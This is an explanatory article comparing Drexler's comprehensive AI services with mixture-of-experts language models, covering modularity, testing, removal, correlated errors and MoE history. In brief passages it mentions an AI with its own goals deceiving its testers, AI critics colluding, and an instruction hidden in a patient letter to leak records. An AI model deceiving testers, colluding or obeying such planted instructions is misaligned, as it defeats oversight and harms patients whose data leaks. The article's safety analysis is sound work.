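# Mixture-of-experts and modularity inside one AI model as a substitute for separate AI services

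## What does it mean to replace many AI services with parts of one model?

An AI service is a system, such as a document translator or a spam filter, that performs a bounded task for a user and that its makers develop, test and run separately. One proposal for making advanced AI safer is to build it as a large collection of such services instead of one general system. The industry has mostly built general systems. A single language model now translates, writes software and answers medical questions with the same network.

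Many of these general models do have parts, however. In a mixture of experts (MoE), some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of text uses only a few of them. The name suggests that one expert might hold the model's knowledge of biology and another its knowledge of law. A developer could then inspect or delete either one, much as a company can withdraw one product and keep selling the rest. Whether this is possible depends on separability, meaning how far people can build, test, limit and remove a part, and hold someone accountable for it, independently of the rest.

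### Comprehensive AI services

The services idea comes chiefly from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed what he called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He argued for it as an alternative to a picture common in writing on AI risk, in which a single superintelligent agent with its own goals rewrites itself to become ever more capable.

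His argument starts from the fact that AI research and development consists of many fairly narrow technical tasks, such as designing a network or tuning the settings of a training run. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, which would speed up progress without any system modifying itself. Stable systems would build other stable systems, and people would test the products before release. A finished translation service would not need to contain the systems that developed it.

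On this account, general ability belongs to the whole collection of services. When no existing service covers a job, a service for developing services builds a new one. In an earlier talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", takes the place of the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence. His favourite example was a superb translator, which would need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and human psychology. It would still only turn one string of characters into another, and it could be superintelligent at that task without having plans.

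The safety case for AI services depends on developers being able to control and test each component. They can choose what information a component learns from, how large it is and what it retains between jobs. They can also test a vision component separately from a planning component, and have independently built systems critique one another's proposals. But Drexler saw no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expected that widespread AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

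He also thought that developers get structure by composing components, as when a self-driving car with a voice interface combines vision, planning and speech recognition. He warned that starting from a unitary system and asking how to divide it easily leads to confusion. He was a little worried that developers can train a whole system at once, from raw input to final output, because its internal parts need not match any task a user would recognize. If that method scaled to very broad abilities, the functions of the parts might not be identifiable or separable, and nobody could train and test them one at a time.

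Drexler doubted that it would scale. In the 2018 talk, he asked what reward one could give a system meant to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would regard that as one task.

### The objection from general-purpose models

Training a language model to predict the next word turned out to work for chemistry and Greek, at least, because text on either subject can be used for it. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early demonstration of how far this approach could go, appeared shortly after Drexler's report.

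Four years later, the forecaster Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) kept much of the services idea but argued that it had left out foundation models, which a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts cheaply to particular jobs. Training a new model from scratch for every task made sense when training was cheap, but it is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In Barnett's invented example, automating any single task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task it is adapted to. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for a hundred tasks, separate systems would cost $100 trillion and adapted ones about $1.1 trillion.

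The exact figures don't matter as long as tasks can share most of the cost. If they can, a few firms will supply the base models, and most services will be built on those few models. This weakens both the economic case for separate services and Drexler's idea of having AI systems criticize one another. A flaw in a base model may appear in everything built on it. Mutual criticism works best when the critic and the system it criticizes fail in different ways, but two adaptations of one model may well miss the same errors.

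One reader of the post argued that all the copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the same memories and largely the same values, which made them much closer to a single entity than to the modular economy Drexler had described. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 "isn't very modular" and counted this against Drexler, though he thought pressure to specialize could still bring modularity back. He also pointed out that, in practice, GPT-4 was a bounded service. Another commenter recalled Drexler saying that the whole ecosystem of services might fit on one floor of the building of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. That seems consistent with the report, since its argument depends on boundaries between systems, and one company could own all of them.

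Drexler has since conceded part of this. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) he wrote that he had had no idea how strong and general language models would become. He still expects specialists to proliferate, with the general model as their coordinator, partly because smaller models take much less computation to train. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) times the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows with the number of parameters, so computation rises with the square of model size. The computation used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. He allows that specialist models also require human expertise. A cardiology model needs someone who knows cardiology to choose its data and judge its answers. Such people rarely work at AI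 companies, which is one reason why scaling up general models has been easier.

This reply puts the boundaries between models. The cardiology model is a separate system that the coordinator calls from outside, so it remains separable. But the coordinator is still a very large general network, and this arrangement doesn't make it any easier to divide internally.

So we might look for the services inside the network, and Drexler's 2019 report already contains a possible example. It describes a mixture-of-experts translation system from 2017 in which a managing component passed sentence fragments to a few experts out of thousands. The experts all started with the same design, but during training they came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them. Drexler took this as evidence that division of labour arises even in tasks that look indivisible.

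The proposal is that if a general model divides into specialists, a developer might get the shared training costs of one large model along with the separate, inspectable parts of a service economy. This requires much more of an expert than Drexler's example did, because a part can contribute to the model's work without being something that anyone could test alone or remove. It also means starting with a unitary system and looking for the pieces, which is the direction Drexler warned about.

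### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". At every stage, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the list has 12,288 numbers.

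The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and a standard layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. In "Anna put the vase down because it was heavy", attention can carry information about the vase to the position of "it". The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each one, and compresses the result back to the original length. In a standard design, the feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of the parameters in the layers.

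Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the hidden state is a running sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer that receives the hidden state *x* computes

*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + FeedForward(*x*′)

and passes *x*″ to the next layer. (Attention also draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the formula omits.) After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for every token that might come next.

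Developers can easily delete a block by dropping its term from the running sum, and the model will still compute an output. That output may be poor, though, because training adjusted every later block with that term present. All the blocks also read from and write to the same list of numbers, whereas a separate service receives its input through an interface that its developers chose and can document.

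Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on text, often trillions of tokens, and after each batch adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Barnett's argument depends on fine-tuning being a cheap way to adapt a model.

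A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model uses only some of them. The most common sparse design is the mixture of experts (MoE). An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward block of a dense layer with many parallel blocks, called experts. A small learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Developers adopted the design mainly to save computation, and it does not assign experts to fields of knowledge.

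### Structural and functional modularity

Two restaurant kitchens can have the same floor plan, with four cooking stations each, but divide the work differently. In one, each order goes to whichever station is free, so closing a station slows the kitchen down but leaves every dish on the menu. In the other, one station makes all the desserts, so closing it means no desserts, while the soup comes out as usual.

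The floor plan corresponds to structural modularity, a division in how a network is built or wired. What disappears from the menu corresponds to functional modularity, a division in what the parts do. A network can have either kind of modularity without the other. For example, four cooks may share one long counter with no partitions even though only one of them knows how to make pastry, which is functional modularity without structural modularity.

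Drexler noticed this gap between structural and functional modularity in systems trained end to end. Such a system may have visibly different components, such as an image network and a separate memory, but what those components learn does not match the distinct tasks of the application. A mixture of experts likewise has structural modularity by design, but researchers have to measure its functional modularity.

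Researchers usually measure it by ablation. They switch off or delete part of the network, for example by setting an expert's output to zero, and test what the model can no longer do. The size of the loss is hard to interpret by itself. It may be small only because other parts can cover for the missing one, or large because removing the part disrupted the running sum that later layers use. The result is more informative when the model loses one ability and keeps the others.

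To see whether a loss is selective, researchers need scores on many subjects. Many use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from high-school biology to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Leading models have scored around 90 percent since 2024, which makes the test nearly useless for ranking them, but it still gives a separate score for each subject. Suppose a model scores 80 percent in both law and biology. If deleting one expert lowers law to 30 percent and leaves biology at 80, the model has lost almost all of its advantage over guessing in law, which is some evidence that the expert is a law module. If all 57 subjects fall to 70 percent, the expert was doing something that every subject needs. Even the first result would not be conclusive, because law questions also require careful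 reading of long passages, and deleting an expert that helped with long passages could change the scores in much the same way.

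## What does a separate service offer that a part of a network may lack?

Suppose researchers found an expert whose deletion removed a model's legal knowledge and nothing else. A developer still wouldn't know whether they could sell a legal adviser without the rest of the model, or test the legal knowledge before release. Deleting a part shows only what the model loses without it. People expect several other things of a separate service, and software engineers had worked out many of them decades before the first large language model.

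### Modules as work assignments

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program. The program takes a list of lines, rotates each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The line "cats chase mice" also appears as "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

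Parnas thought most programmers would draw a flowchart and turn each step into a module, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing lines of text. These modules all work on the same tables in memory, so if a programmer later decides to store the characters differently, every module has to change. Parnas preferred to identify the decisions likely to change and hide each one inside its own module, which he called information hiding. In his version, a single module stores the lines. The other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 40, so they don't have to change if it stores the text differently.

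He regarded a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". He also pointed out that the two versions might be identical in the form that the computer runs but would still differ in the source code and documents that people use to change and understand the program.

This is a problem for anyone trying to find modules in a neural network. Training directly produces the running form, a very long list of parameters. The developers also have the network's design and training data, but neither normally records which parameters do which job. The running form also resembles the flowchart version, because every block of a transformer reads and writes the same hidden state, much as the flowchart modules all use the same tables.

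### One letter, two systems

Suppose a hospital wants to translate a discharge letter from Polish into English. It could use a dispatcher that classifies the job as translation and sends the letter to a model that only translates. Or it could give the letter to one large general model, where the parts activated by the letter produce the translation.

Commercial systems already dispatch requests between whole models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chatbot, ChatGPT, used a fast model for most questions and a slower one, which reasons at length before answering, for hard ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". This router picks a whole model for each message, while the router in a mixture of experts picks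 sub-networks for each token. Microsoft describes a newer dispatcher in *Model router in Foundry Models*, and the internet company Cloudflare also has one. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), Cloudflare's dispatcher scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context.

GPT-5 only partly matches what Drexler had in mind, since both of its main models are general and could translate the letter, write software or discuss law. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system closer to his idea, in which small models each learn from carefully chosen data in one domain, and a coordinating model splits up a query and sends them the pieces.

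The hospital's two arrangements may differ in seven respects. Each is drawn from something that Drexler, Parnas or both want from a component, though neither lists them in this form.

| Property | What it means | How a part of a network could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development | A team can build or change the part without changing the others. | Researchers retrain or replace the part alone, and the rest of the model works as well as before. |
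| Separate testing | Testers can run the part alone and rely on the results. | The part's scores alone predict how it behaves inside the full model. |
| Limited capability | The part can do its own task and little else. | It fails at other tasks even when testers try hard to make it succeed. |
| Limited information | The part has only the information that its developers chose to give it. | Neither questions nor brief retraining bring out the excluded material. |
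| Clean removal | An operator can take the part away and lose only its function. | After deletion, one ability falls to the level of a model that never learned it, and the others stay put. |
| Independent failure | A fault in one part does not spread to the others or recur in them. | Damage to one part leaves the others' results unchanged, and two parts share no more errors than two separately built models do. |
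| Clear responsibility | Investigators can tell which part caused an error and who answers for it. | They can name the part from records, and repairing it removes the error. |

### Development and testing

The company that makes the translator can retrain it on recent medical Polish without changing the other services behind the dispatcher, so earlier safety tests of those services remain valid. Retraining a general model on the same material may change how it answers questions about chemistry, so a careful developer has to repeat the old tests. Being able to change one service without retesting the others is the main safety argument for separate development, though Parnas valued separate development because teams could work without much communication. In a mixture of experts, a developer could retrain one expert and leave the rest alone, but the whole network learned together, and the other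 parts may depend on how that expert used to behave.

Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook by Richard Gauthier and Stephen Pont that recommends testing each module independently. Drexler adds that an AI system with its own goals may have an incentive to deceive its testers, which makes good results ambiguous. Testers avoid that ambiguity if they can examine a component outside any such system.

OpenAI tested GPT-5's models separately. On prompts designed to trick a model into helping with non-violent crime, the reasoning model gave safe answers 99.5 percent of the time and the fast model 93.4 percent. A single score for the whole system would have hidden this difference, and that score could have changed whenever OpenAI adjusted the dispatcher.

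Testing services separately, however, misses faults that arise when they are combined. The translator may correctly copy a date as 03/04, meaning 3 April, and a booking service that puts the month first may then reserve a bed for 4 March. Drexler expected unintended interactions between services to be routine, and he also saw a role for testing the whole system.

An expert inside a network is harder to test separately than a service is, because it takes in hidden states rather than text. To test how well it translates, a tester has to run it with the layers before and after it, and the score then measures how they all perform together.

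### Capability and information

Drexler's superb translator would know a great deal but only translate, and that limit could protect the hospital. If somebody hid an instruction in the letter to send them the patient's records, a system that can only turn Polish into English would translate the instruction, while a general model that can also search files and send messages might obey it. Attackers do plant such instructions in web pages and documents, and OpenAI trains its models to ignore them.

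Drexler argues that if certain material is absent from a component's training and inputs, it will also be absent from the output. A component can infer some things it was not given, but only within limits, and it could not work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. It also cannot pass information it lacks to another component, whatever code the two use to communicate. If the translator receives only the letter, it cannot leak the patient's other records. An expert offers no such assurance, because attention may already have added information from elsewhere in the conversation to the hidden state that the expert receives.

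Drexler also expected components to reliably lack skills far from their task, as a vision system would lack theorem-proving, because developers who want a fast, cheap product have no reason to pay for them. That assumption is less safe for language models, since a translator trained on enough text would presumably also learn much about chemistry, law and programming. A component's task is therefore weak evidence that its capabilities are limited, whether it is a separate service or part of a network. Testers have to try to bring out the unwanted skill, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain that information.

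OpenAI did make one such distinction between GPT-5's two main models. As a precaution, it treated the reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But all the GPT-5 models learned from broad data, so separating them probably does little to limit the information each one has. The specialists that Belova and colleagues propose should limit it more. Belova and colleagues also expect these specialists to be easier to validate, which seems plausible for small models with narrow jobs but is so far only a prediction.

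### Removal

A programmer can easily remove a module from a system only if the remaining modules don't use it. In Parnas's program, the module that stores the lines doesn't need the modules that rotate or print them, so a programmer can discard those and build something new on what is left, such as a program that answers questions about the text. Parnas considered this one-way dependence a separate virtue from information hiding, and he thought a program could have either without the other.

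If the hospital finds that the translation service mistranslates dosages, the operator can withdraw it the same afternoon. Services that never call it will keep working. Others, such as one that summarizes foreign letters, may stop, but the operator can find out in advance which ones call it.

OpenAI has removed whole models in this way. It took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but users objected, and it gave the model back to paying customers within a week (Willison, 2025). It later set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). OpenAI did not need to retrain the remaining models for these changes. Dispatch makes such exchanges easier. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, describes it as turning models into interchangeable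 commodities.

Removing an ability matters most when developers discover a dangerous one after release, because removal does not rely on the model refusing to use it. In a single large model, the parameters that handle Polish medical terms may also help it answer questions from Polish patients or recognize the same drugs in English, so deleting them could damage those abilities. The model could also still translate using parameters that nobody deleted. To tell whether the ability is gone, researchers would ideally compare the edited model with one that never learned it.

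### Failure

A second model that checks the translation would miss an error if it made the same mistake as the translator, such as reading "twice a day" in the letter as "every two days". To keep such critics independent, Drexler recommends using many components with different histories, information and objectives. Collusion would also be hard, because any one critic could expose a deception by the rest.

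Separate services protect one another from some failures. A corrupted file in the translator, for example, doesn't affect the other models. But when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, which covered 71 models and questions with three wrong options each, the models agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another, which covered 349 models and mostly questions with nine wrong options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

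Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If a hospital bought its translator from one of these firms and its checker from the other, the two might make much the same errors.

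Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would share more errors than random choice predicts. And where the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and have it counted as a shared error. But neither point easily explains why models from the same company agree more. Shared mistakes also affect how well one model can check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

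Letting the models vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

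Separate models aren't perfectly independent, so it would be unfair to demand that of the parts of a network. The useful comparison is with the errors that separate models share in practice.

### Responsibility

When the hospital discovers the wrong dose, it will want to know what caused the error and who should fix it. Gauthier and Pont expected programmers to be able to trace errors to specific modules, and Parnas treated a module as somebody's job from the start. With a dispatcher, the hospital can use a log to confirm that the translator handled the letter, then call the translator's maker. Drexler thought that observing which services a system uses could also give early warning. A system that organizes food production has good reason to use cooking and delivery services, but someone should investigate if it uses one that synthesizes neurotoxins.

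Such a log may not show what caused a bad answer. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch ChatGPT to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. The system chose a model for each message, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT reproduced in Willison (2025). If an answer is bad, the fault may lie with the model or with the decision to send the message there. Long tasks make this harder to judge. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how Cloudflare's dispatcher will keep track of the stakes over a long session. For example, an instruction to delete an old copy looks trivial unless one knows that the copy is the hospital's only backup.

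A mixture of experts could produce a far more detailed log, listing the experts that the router chose for every token of the letter. This would help an investigator only if those experts had identifiable jobs. However, one developer trained the whole model, so the hospital knows which company to complain to, whereas the makers of a separate dispatcher, translator and checker can blame one another.

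### How large would the services be?

The seven properties hold at a service's interfaces, so they are much less useful if each service is very large. The economist Robin Hanson discussed how large services might be in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He defines a lump as a set of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several would. He observed that Drexler and his critics all think the insides of services are harder to see and control than the interfaces between them. They disagree about how much will end up inside services.

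The critics whom Hanson quotes expect AI to come in large, general systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that systems trained end to end had repeatedly beaten more structured ones, as in vision and language. He thought services would come first, but that a single general agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build one. Another critic pointed out that when many services need similar faculties, merging them is probably more efficient, and that developers who insist on interfaces people can understand will struggle to compete. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report, worried that if people have to check each sub-task in a search for a cancer cure, the cure might arrive hours or even months later than one from a unified agent.

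Hanson leaned towards smaller services. Economists study a similar choice in firms, which can make a component themselves or buy it. Firms do better to make what needs close coordination with their central decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why, he argued, most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. By this reasoning, a hospital can easily buy the translation of one letter, but would find it harder to divide a foreign patient's care among separate services, because a good translation depends on the medical history and the next appointment depends on the translation.

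Later events give each side some support. General models combine many abilities in one very large system, and OpenAI said when it launched GPT-5 that it planned to merge the system's abilities into a single model. In December 2025, it also stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users to its reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Yet Cloudflare launched its dispatcher less than a year later. InfoQ reported that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the dispatcher's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from Anthropic, at a third of the cost. Cost seems to explain much of this merging and dividing, and the boundaries companies draw to save money may not be the ones a safety engineer would choose.

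### Mixtures of experts in Drexler's report

Drexler's own account of how a system could find the right service comes close to describing a mixture of experts. He imagines a space in which every task is a point and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services are larger tiles, and a system that develops new services fills the gaps. To find a service for a task, a computer could represent each of them as a list of numbers, *t* for the task and *s* for the service, and score the match with a standard formula:

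score(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

To compute *t* · *s*, the computer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then divides by |*t*| and |*s*|, the lists' lengths as vectors, to keep the score between −1 and 1. The score is usually close to 0 for unrelated lists of many numbers. The computer uses the service with the highest score, or the top few.

Drexler notes that neural networks already contain operations much like this, and gives mixtures of experts and online shops that match customers to products as examples. He describes what such an operation selects inside a network as a fine-grained "service", though he puts the word in quotation marks.

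This is probably the best support in his report for treating experts as services, but it concerns only how a system chooses. An online shop can use the same arithmetic to choose between kettles from two factories. The kettles were made separately, and the shop can stop selling either one, but neither fact follows from the arithmetic.

Drexler argues that the best divisions between experts would be soft. In his discussion of translation, he supposes that some modules might learn mainly from texts on chemistry and others from history or mathematics. He expects the chemistry modules to benefit from what models learn in mathematics, and work on the history of chemistry to draw on both chemistry and history. Developers would choose the divisions for efficiency and effectiveness, "not to restrict the capabilities of any part". He also compares mixtures of experts with the brain, where different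 tasks activate different tissue, and says the design can increase a network's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation.

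## How did mixtures of experts develop, and what are they for?

Drexler valued mixtures of experts partly because they add capacity with little extra computation, but their inventors wanted to split one hard problem into several easier ones. A single network trained on different tasks often learns slowly and generalizes poorly, because adjustments that help with one task interfere with another. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues addressed this in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) by training several small networks, the experts, together with a router, which they called a gating network. When the answer is wrong, training mainly changes the experts that handled the example, so the others keep what they have learned.

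A developer could divide the work in advance and train each expert on its own share, as Hampshire and Waibel did in 1989. Jacobs and colleagues instead wanted the division to emerge during training, and whether it does depends on how one measures the error.

### Cooperative and competitive errors

Suppose the right answer to an example is *d*, expert *i* outputs *oᵢ*, and the gating network gives that expert a share *pᵢ*, with all the shares adding up to 1. Earlier systems blended the outputs and compared the blend with the right answer:

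*E*(cooperative) = |*d* − Σ *pᵢoᵢ*|²

Suppose the right answer is 10, and two experts with equal shares output 6 and 14. The blend is 10, so the error is zero and training changes neither expert, although both are wrong. Each expert's target also depends on the other's output. If the first expert's output rises to 7, the blend becomes 10.5, and training adjusts both experts. According to Jacobs and colleagues, this coupling tends to produce solutions that use many experts for every example.

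Their alternative supposes that the gating network picks a single expert at random, using the shares as probabilities, and takes the average squared error of that pick:

*E*(competitive) = Σ *pᵢ*|*d* − *oᵢ*|²

Outputs of 6 and 14 now give an error of 16. The error reaches zero only if every expert with a share above zero outputs 10. Each expert therefore has to produce the whole answer, and a change in one expert no longer changes the target for the others.

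The competitive error also trains the gating network to divide the examples among the experts. If the target is 10 and the two experts output 9 and 14, their squared errors are 1 and 16, and the average is 8.5. Training raises the share of any expert whose error is below the average, so the first expert's share grows. Training then adjusts this expert more strongly on similar examples, which makes it better at them and raises its share again. The second expert's share of these examples shrinks, and it adapts to others.

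In their experiments, Jacobs and colleagues used a refined version:

*E* = −log Σ *pᵢ* exp(−½|*d* − *oᵢ*|²)

The refined version of the competitive error fixes a weakness that matters most early in training. If two experts with equal shares miss the answer by 2 and 3, the simple version gives them corrections of size 2 and 3, so the worse expert changes more. The refined version accounts for how well each expert did relative to the other, and the corrections become about 1.8 and 0.2. The expert that already fits better therefore learns faster, and the two soon diverge.

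### The vowel experiment

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on four vowels, roughly those in "heed", "hid", "had" and "hod", spoken by 75 men, women and children. For each recording, the networks received the two lowest resonant frequencies of the speaker's vocal tract. On a plot of these frequencies, "heed" overlaps with "hid" and "had" with "hod". Each expert could divide the plot only with a single straight line.

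The researchers compared mixtures of four and eight experts with ordinary networks that had about as many parameters. They trained every system on 50 of the speakers and tested it on the other 25, repeating this 25 times for each design. All the designs classified 90 percent of the test examples correctly, but the mixtures learned faster. They reached the target error after 1,124 passes through the data with four experts and 1,083 with eight, while the ordinary networks took 2,209 and 2,435.

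In one run, all eight experts at first moved towards the same compromise line, and then small differences between them grew. One expert came to separate "heed" from "hid", while two others each supplied part of the slightly curved boundary between "had" and "hod". The remaining five had shares of practically zero. In every run, only two or three experts stayed in use.

These experts are fairly close to Drexler's services, since a person can describe and even draw what each one does. But the problem had two obvious halves, which is rarely true of language. A companion paper on vowels, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1990), also reported that the division between experts depended strongly on what information the gating network received.

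Two of the inventors, Jordan and Jacobs, soon arranged experts in a tree, where one gating network chooses a branch and others choose within it. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (1994) describes a version whose training alternates between estimating which expert is responsible for each example and refitting the experts to those estimates. They tested it on predicting a robot's movements.

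### Conditional computation

In most of this early work, the mixture of experts was the whole model. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers inside a deeper network and suggested that leaving most experts switched off could save computation. Researchers call this conditional computation. A network needs many parameters to absorb a lot of information, but in a dense network every extra parameter adds arithmetic for every token. If each token uses only four experts, a developer can increase the number of experts from 32 to 4,096 while the arithmetic per token stays about the same.

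The idea was hard to put into practice because AI chips are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between different paths, and they work efficiently only on large batches. If each example uses 4 of 256 experts, a batch of 1,000 examples gives each expert only about 16. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) gave each expert a larger batch by pooling examples from many chips. They put a mixture-of-experts layer between the layers of an older kind of language model, which reads text one word at a time. This seems to be the work behind the translation system that Drexler described.

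For a hidden state *x*, their router works as follows:

1. It multiplies *x* by a learned table of numbers to get a score for each expert.
2. It adds random noise to each score. The amount of noise also depends on *x* and on learned parameters.
3. It keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity.
4. It turns the scores into weights with a standard function called softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The chosen experts' weights add up to 1, and all the others are exactly zero.

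The layer then runs only the chosen experts and adds up their weighted outputs:

*y* = Σ *Gᵢ*(*x*) *Eᵢ*(*x*)

Here *Gᵢ*(*x*) is the weight of expert *i* and *Eᵢ*(*x*) is its output. If four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 after the noise, and *k* is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer does not run the other two.

This is the same kind of blend as in the cooperative error of 1991. Training compares only the model's final prediction with the correct next word, so two experts that the router often picks together can again make up for each other's mistakes. The competitive error kept the number of active experts small by rewarding each one for being right by itself, whereas here the limit *k* caps that number directly.

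The method was very effective at saving computation. Shazeer and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain likely candidates for the next word, so lower is better. With 4,096 experts, four of them active, perplexity was 24 percent lower than for models that did the same amount of computation without the extra experts. On a larger body of news text, results kept improving up to 65,536 experts but got worse at 131,072, perhaps because each expert was then trained on too little of the text.

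### Collapse and load balancing

Shazeer and colleagues found that, without intervention, the router tends to send every token to the same few experts. One expert may start with slightly higher scores by chance and so process more tokens. Since training on a token improves only the experts that process it, that expert soon becomes better than the rest, and the router learns to score it higher still.

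Most of the experts in the vowel experiment also fell out of use, which did no harm. But in a large language model, every unused expert takes up memory on an expensive chip, and the other chips sit idle until those holding the most used experts finish their work.

To fix this, Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective. One rises when some experts receive much more total weight than others, and the other rises when some receive many more examples. They tried different strengths of the penalties in a model with 256 experts. With no penalty, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load and perplexity was 39.8. With either penalty or both, the busiest expert had at most 1.47 times the average load and perplexity fell to 35.6 or 35.7. Balancing therefore improved both the predictions and the use of the hardware.

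Three Google researchers later replaced the two penalties with a simpler one. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, define it for *N* experts as

loss = α · *N* · Σ *fᵢPᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, *Pᵢ* is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose α = 0.01. With four experts, the loss might look like this:

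| Routing | Fractions of tokens (*f*) | Average probabilities (*P*) | *N* · Σ *fᵢPᵢ* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| Uneven | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.72 | 0.0172 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.88 | 0.0388 |

In the uneven case, the sum is 0.70 × 0.55 plus three times 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.43, and multiplying by four gives 1.72. The formula needs both quantities because *f* comes from counting tokens and so changes in jumps, which means training cannot use it alone to find small adjustments that would lower it. *P* changes smoothly, and because the formula multiplies each probability by the matching fraction, training pushes down the busiest expert's probability hardest.

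Nothing in the formula depends on what the tokens are about. (Whether balancing still discourages experts from specializing by subject is a separate question.)

### GShard, Switch Transformer and DeepSeekMoE

Google brought the design to transformers at very large scale with a translation model described in *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The model used a mixture-of-experts layer in place of every other feed-forward block and sent each token to at most two experts. The largest version had 2,048 experts per layer and 600 billion parameters in total.

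GShard also makes a rare comparison between one model and many separate ones. Lepikhin and colleagues trained a separate model to translate each of 100 languages into English. Together these models had about 40 billion parameters, and training them would have taken a single processor core 29 years. The largest mixture took 22 core-years and beat them by an average of 13.5 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Part of that gain must come from the mixture's size, but a mixture with 37 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the separate models combined, still beat them by 8.2 points and took about 6 core-years.

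Barnett's argument relies on much the same saving, which comes from sharing. Lepikhin and colleagues considered assigning parts of the network to particular languages, but there were too many possible arrangements to search by hand, so they let the router learn an arrangement without any information about which languages were related. Adding experts mostly helped languages with plenty of training text. Languages with little text gained more from what the model had learned about the others, and Lepikhin and colleagues noted that extra experts weaken this effect because less of the network is shared.

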